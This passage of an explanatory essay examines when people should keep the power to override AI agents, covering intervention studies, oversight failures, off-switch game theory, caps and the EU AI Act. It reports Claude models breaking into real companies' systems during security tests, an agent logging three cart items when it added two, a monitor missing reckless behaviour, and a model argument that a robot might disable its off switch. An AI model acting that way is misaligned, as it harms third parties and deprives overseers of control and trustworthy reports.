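On these figures, overrides could raise the success rate by at most 21 points in monitoring and 75 points in serving code. The real gain may be smaller, because if OpenAI counts a task as aided whenever someone stepped in, those points will include tasks that the agent would have finished anyway. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one intervention, but not how many of them would have failed without one.

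Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of ordinary coding work with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Knowing the subject seemed to matter most when something went wrong. In sessions that hit trouble, novices still achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts.

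Experts also interrupted less. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice's. This suggests that expert supervision doesn't require frequent intervention, but the comparison is partly circular. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people whose corrections worked were more likely to count as experts.

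### Errors that overseers miss

A person can't correct an error they haven't noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI. They excluded attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
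| Compare annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most failures on the recipe task, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetiser section. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and after looking away, some struggled to work out what had happened.

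These results don't show that supervision made the agent worse, because nobody ran it alone on the same tasks. When a supervisor misses an error, as doctors with automation bias do, no performance is lost to overriding, but supervision also brings none of the benefit people expect from it.

A clearer display had limited benefits. In a second study, with 12 people, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, often accepting a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A summary of what the task required worked best. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples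 are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but speed and confidence are poor measures of whether people catch more mistakes.

### Whether supervising erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight gets worse the longer people do it. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails.

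They argue that, within a working day, people who must approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely and lose track of what the agent is doing. Over months, these people also stop practising the analysis they would need to judge its work, and beginners may never learn it. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

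Rest or a change of task might cure the fatigue, but it wouldn't restore lost skill. People who have lost skill choose worse replacements for the agent's actions than they once did, and are probably worse at judging when to step in. If they realise this and override less, the performance lost to overriding need not grow. The risk is greater if they keep overriding as often as before because they still think of themselves as experts.

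The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on research into older kinds of automation and on early studies of AI users. The harm also depends on which skill people lose. In Anthropic's coding sessions, people in software jobs reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other occupations, 34% against 29% when the session produced code. Forgetting how to program may do less harm than forgetting how the business, the data or the experiment works. To measure the loss, researchers could have some people supervise agents for several months while others do the same work themselves, then test both groups on finding and fixing an agent's errors.

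### What a direct test would compare

Researchers could measure how much interventions hurt or help performance by giving the same agent the same tasks and randomly assigning each run to one of three conditions.

| Condition | Hypothetical success rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 80% |
| The person intervenes whenever they like | 76% |
| The person intervenes only when the agent asks | 84% |

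With these invented results, free intervention would lower the score by four percentage points, while help on request would raise it by four. The person could help but would be worse than the agent at deciding when. If free intervention did best, people would be catching errors that the agent didn't recognise. That could easily happen, since a model can be about as confident when wrong as when right, as GPT-5-mini was in the study by Xu and colleagues.

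Researchers would also need to record whether each intervention replaced an action or only added information, and to test people working alone to learn whether the person or the agent is stronger. They would need far more than 27 tasks. An experiment with independent runs needs about 900 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate from 80% to 85%.

Individual overrides are easier to study in computer work. Researchers can save the complete state of a test computer just before someone steps in, then let a copy of the agent continue from there without the person. Waymo's engineers do something similar when they replay a takeover, but they have to guess how other drivers would have reacted, whereas a sealed test computer involves no one else. The agent may act differently each time, so researchers would run several copies and compare their average result with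 what happened after the override. TasteVal would suit this method well. Experts could watch Opus 5.5 work and replace any experiment they thought was a mistake.

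## How much power to override people should keep

Supervisors should not necessarily lose the power to step in, even if an experiment showed that they lower an agent's success rate. They might prevent a rare disaster that the experiment was too short to include, and some reasons for human authority have nothing to do with performance. Their power could also be limited in many ways without being removed. The best choice depends on what supervisors know that the agent doesn't, and on whether they would notice a serious failure in time.

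### A robot that doesn't always obey

The simplest way to let someone override a robot is to make the robot follow every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared such a robot with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In their model, the robot's only aim is to get the person what they want. The person knows how much each option is worth to them but sometimes orders the wrong one, more rarely when the mistake would be costly. The robot has to work out these values from the orders. Milli and colleagues define two measures:

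obedience = chance that the robot does what the person orders

autonomy advantage = average value of the robot's actions − average value of the actions ordered

The autonomy advantage is what the person would lose if their orders always prevailed, so it is an override loss under another name.

Suppose a woman orders tea from a robot four times out of five and coffee the rest of the time. She always prefers tea, so her coffee orders are mistakes. Tea is worth 10 to her and coffee is worth 6. An obedient robot delivers an average value of 9.2. A robot that has worked out her preference brings tea every time and delivers 10. Its obedience is 80% and its autonomy advantage is 0.8.

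Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that models a person correctly and acts on its best estimate of what they want does at least as well, on average, as an obedient one. It does better if the person ever makes mistakes. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best option. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of that.

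The result depends on the robot's model. Suppose the woman orders coffee only when she has slept badly, and on those days coffee is worth 10 to her and tea is worth 6. A robot whose model leaves out sleep will treat these orders as slips too.

| Why she orders coffee | Obedient robot | Robot that always brings tea | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mistake | 9.2 | 10 | +0.8 |
| She slept badly and wants it | 10 | 9.2 | −0.8 |

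Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions that differed in ten features. A robot whose model of the person's preferences left out features that mattered could do worse than an obedient robot. One whose model included irrelevant features still beat the obedient robot, and it disobeyed less. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out important ones.

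Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, but checks whether it would have followed each one if that were the only order it had received. With a standard method of estimating preferences and a correct model, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Some driverless cars already disobey in a limited way, by rejecting dangerous advice from remote staff.

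### Letting a fallible person press the off switch

The most drastic override is to switch a robot off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot trying to help someone would do best to allow this. The robot is considering an action but is unsure whether the person would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

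If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because the person will allow good actions and stop bad ones. A fallible person may stop good actions and approve bad ones. The table below gives the average result when a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth -10 and switching off is worth 0.

| Chance that the action is good | Robot acts at once | Robot asks a person who never errs | Robot asks a person who errs 10% of the time |
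|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

With equal stakes like these, asking helps only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

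In their full model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

benefit of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's true value, and C is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the person's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the person presses the switch at random, R is zero, so waiting can't help.

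A robot that is less sure than its evidence justifies is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. This is a reason not to build robots to be as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. The model assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their use of the switch. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide.

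A confident robot will calculate the same benefit from waiting whether it is right or wrong. Designers therefore can't safely let the robot decide whether its off switch should work, since the switch matters most when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a woman's computer. The code works on only one version of her operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code is for, but only she knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

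Code that matches the computer is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new, which runs faster. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly and is worth -1, while new code on the old version crashes the computer and is worth -5. Not running the code is worth 0.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides alone | 0.5 |
| The assistant always asks, and the woman decides | 1 |
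| The assistant runs old code without asking but asks about new code | 1.75 |
| The assistant tells her which code it has, and she decides | 2 |

If the assistant can only ask "shall I run it?", giving the woman a full veto is better than giving her none, but a veto over only the new code is better still. She needs a say over the new code because it might crash her computer. But she can't tell which code the assistant has, so if she can also veto the old code, she will block it whenever she has the old version. Once the assistant can tell her which code it has, she should decide every time.

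Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can counterintuitively mean that the AI should ask less often.

### The power to override as insurance

People often defend human control by pointing to disasters that hardly ever happen. The power to override then works like insurance, with a small regular cost and an occasional large benefit:

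net value per case = chance of a disaster × loss × share of disasters the person prevents − cost of ordinary overrides

Suppose one case in 10,000 would bring a loss of 1,000 units, and the person would prevent half of these disasters. The power to override then saves an average of 0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 0.05 units per case. If ordinary overrides lose an average of 0.01 units per case, the net gain is 0.04 units per case.

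The answer changes if the person rarely detects the failure.

| Share of disasters prevented | Benefit per case | Net value after ordinary overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 1% | 0.001 | −0.009 |

To prevent a disaster, the person has to notice the problem, act in time and do something that works. If the chances of these are 60%, 50% and 80%, the person prevents only 24% of disasters. People may also cause disasters by intervening. If this caused one of the same size in one case out of 100,000, it would add another 0.01 units to the average loss per case.

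A system's good track record is weak evidence that people don't need the power to override it. If the true rate of disasters is one in 10,000, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none in 10,000 cases. In this example, where the person prevents half of the disasters, the power to override is worth keeping as long as disasters occur more often than once in 50,000 cases. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 cases without a disaster.

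The same uncertainty makes it easy to defend almost any override by imagining a large enough loss. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the loss would have to exceed 20,000 units to justify the same drop in performance. Anyone who makes this argument should say how likely and how large they think the disaster is, and why a person would catch it.

People can often keep most of the benefit of overrides while losing less performance, because the benefit comes from emergencies and the loss comes from ordinary cases. If a rule prevented four fifths of the losses from ordinary overrides but left the emergency stop alone, the loss would fall to 0.002 units per case. The person would then need to prevent only 2% of disasters, instead of 10%, to offset the loss.

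### A failure that task scores don't show

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models disregarded evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

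The models had to find a hidden piece of information. A score based only on whether they found it would not show that they had attacked a real company in the process, and a reckless model might score better than a careful one. Anthropic's checks before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person would have had plenty of time to step in, but the power to stop them didn't help because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. Anthropic discovered the incidents only by searching its records afterwards. It disclosed the first three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

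The first search covered about 141,000 records and the first three incidents involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. Someone who watched a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Software can monitor far more runs than people can. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. However, another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. A person who relied on the model's own account could make the same mistake.

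Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Limiting what an agent can do may therefore be easier and more reliable than expecting a person to notice when it does something wrong.

### Small adjustments, caps and floors

One way to reduce the performance lost to ordinary overrides is to limit their size. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in experiments where people predicted school students' ranks in a maths test on a scale from 1 to 100. A statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts and chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own. In one experiment, with 816 participants, this choice depended on whether they could change the model's forecasts, but hardly at all on how much they could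 change them.

| Change allowed to each forecast | Share choosing the model | Average change made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

In a later experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9, and those who used the model unchanged had an average error of 18.2, which is too close to tell apart. The error was 20.3 for people who could adjust the forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those randomly offered free adjustment.

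Letting people make small adjustments helped mainly because it persuaded more of them to use the model. The adjustments themselves improved almost nothing. If 47% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, these figures imply an average error of about 21.5. If 71% use it with small adjustments, the average falls to 19.8. If an employer could require everyone to use the model, the average would be 18.2.

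The experiments could not show the main drawback of such a limit, because participants had no information that the model lacked. A 10-point limit would block the large, well-founded changes that often help in business forecasting. It would also prevent someone from correcting a disastrous error.

In an experiment on airline passengers, participants who could completely replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts were about as willing to use it as those limited to small changes. But their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who had to accept or reject the whole model.

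Caps and floors limit the algorithm instead of the person. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), Chen, Hu and Li give the example of a petrol station where an algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager sets a cap of $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the most profitable price is $4.95, the cap reduces the error from 15 cents to 5. If the most profitable price is $5.20, the cap increases the error from 10 cents to 20.

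A cap that is never below the best decision can't do harm, but if it is set too high it rarely does any good. Chen and colleagues found that when an algorithm has plenty of data and gets more accurate as the data grow, a fixed human limit usually adds nothing. They identify three situations where it can still help:

- The algorithm ignores something important, such as competitors' prices.
- It assumes the wrong relationship, for instance that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.
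- Its data contain errors.

More data won't necessarily fix any of these problems. A cap also protects better than a limit on adjustments, because it can stop an extreme decision even when nobody is watching. But it works only if someone foresaw which decisions would be extreme. A price cap, for example, would not have stopped a model from breaking into a company's computers.

### Choosing who may override, and in which cases

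Another option is to give the power only to people who have used it well. About 10% of the bail judges did better than their risk tool, so a court could in theory let only those judges depart from it. But those judges are hard to identify. On a task with two possible answers, someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than a coin toss. Many people never make that many, and courts often can't observe the outcomes.

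New staff have no track record, and a record from ordinary cases is weak evidence of who would notice a disaster. It would make sense to restrict routine overrides to people with a good record but let everyone use the emergency stop.

Organisations can also divide the work by case. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing these people the AI's prediction added hardly any benefit. But this policy leaves nobody to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

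Always following whichever side is more confident, the person or the AI, can in some situations do worse than either would alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that the same is true of any fixed rule for combining their judgments into one answer, unless the rule always follows the same side. Even then, the rule may switch sides only when the other is completely certain. The proof assumes that the person and the AI each give a probability that the answer is "yes", and that both are calibrated. This means, for example, that "yes" is right in 80% of the cases where the person says 80%.

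For example, suppose the person and the AI each assess the same 100 cases:

| Number of cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | All yes |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | All no |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | All no |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 yes, 25 no |

Both are calibrated, and each is right in 75 cases. When they disagree, the one who says 80% is more confident than the one who says 30%, but is always wrong, so following the more confident side gives only 65 right answers. Following the less confident side when they disagree would give 85, but nobody could know this from the probabilities alone, without a record of who was right in past disagreements.

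The theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to work on every task just because both sides know how reliable they are. Teams can still succeed, because organisations can learn from records of past disagreements or combine judgements they have good reason to consider independent. Real people are also often badly calibrated, which makes the problem harder.

The exception for complete certainty supports a modest override, in which one side normally decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues mention sports in which a machine makes the calls it is certain about, such as whether a tennis ball was out. A person could correct an AI in the same way, as when a doctor knows that a patient has broken a leg. This is less safe in practice than in the theorem, because people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

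### Helping people use what only they know

People may override badly because they combine their own knowledge with the algorithm's forecast in the wrong way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

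Imagine that a shop manager always splits the difference between the two forecasts:

| Product | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's own forecast | Average of the two | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a promotion the algorithm doesn't know about | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| With nothing unusual | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The manager should depart further from the algorithm for the promotion and not at all for the ordinary product. In the first experiment, adjusting too little in cases like the promotion and too much in cases like the ordinary product increased prediction errors by 20–61%. A limit on adjustments would have reduced the manager's mistake with the ordinary product but made the mistake with the promotion worse.

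In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced errors by 25%, presumably because people could see which of their information the algorithm lacked. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced errors by 34%. These were online experiments, so professionals with settled habits might respond differently.

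The question an organisation asks its staff can have a similar effect. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The algorithm then takes the answer as an input. The paper proves that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. In the example, the manager would answer "40 more" for the promoted product and "no change" for the other, so her poor guess of 80 would not enter the calculation.

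This approach suits forecasts, because a manager can state what she knows as a number. It would be harder to use for a driver who sees a child about to run into the road.

### Reasons for human authority other than performance

Accountability may be one good reason for people to keep the final say, even where this lowers measured performance. Someone harmed by a decision may want to know who made it, ask for the reasons and challenge them. An organisation can hold its staff responsible only if they had the time, information and power to decide differently. Otherwise they are blamed for decisions they couldn't change, as can happen to a doctor who formally has the last word on an AI's diagnosis.

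Another is legitimacy, the right to make a decision on other people's behalf. A risk tool can estimate which defendants are likely to commit a crime, but it can't settle how many harmless people a court should detain to prevent one. Citizens may reasonably want elected officials or judges to decide that. This is a good argument for letting these officials and judges set the threshold for detention and hear appeals, but a weaker one for letting every judge rearrange the tool's ranking of individual defendants.

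Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, adds that people must be able to veto automated decisions that harm people with certain characteristics, such as dual citizenship. Such harm may not show up in a system's average accuracy.

Herrmann also values overrides as a way to learn. A plant operator might ignore a warning that a pump is about to fail, keep a spare ready and see how long the pump lasts. This may lead to a worse result that day, but the operator learns whether the warnings are reliable. Interventions can also help people develop their own abilities. However, Herrmann thinks they should be exceptions, and that an organisation whose staff repeatedly have to correct an AI should replace it or change its settings.

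These reasons don't remove the loss in performance. When judges override a better risk tool badly, for instance, the public bears the extra offences and missed hearings. People could still prefer to have judges decide, but they should know roughly how much harm that choice causes and who suffers it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU has made the power to override a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and medicine. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's website says that the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

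- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

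The rules are stricter for AI that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

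Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but nobody has to show that overrides improve results. The article still allows many of the limits described above. An employer could probably require written reasons for an override, ask a second person to review it or reserve routine overrides for trained staff. A system that let people change its output by no more than two points, with no way to reject it, would be harder to defend, because under the law they should be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation".
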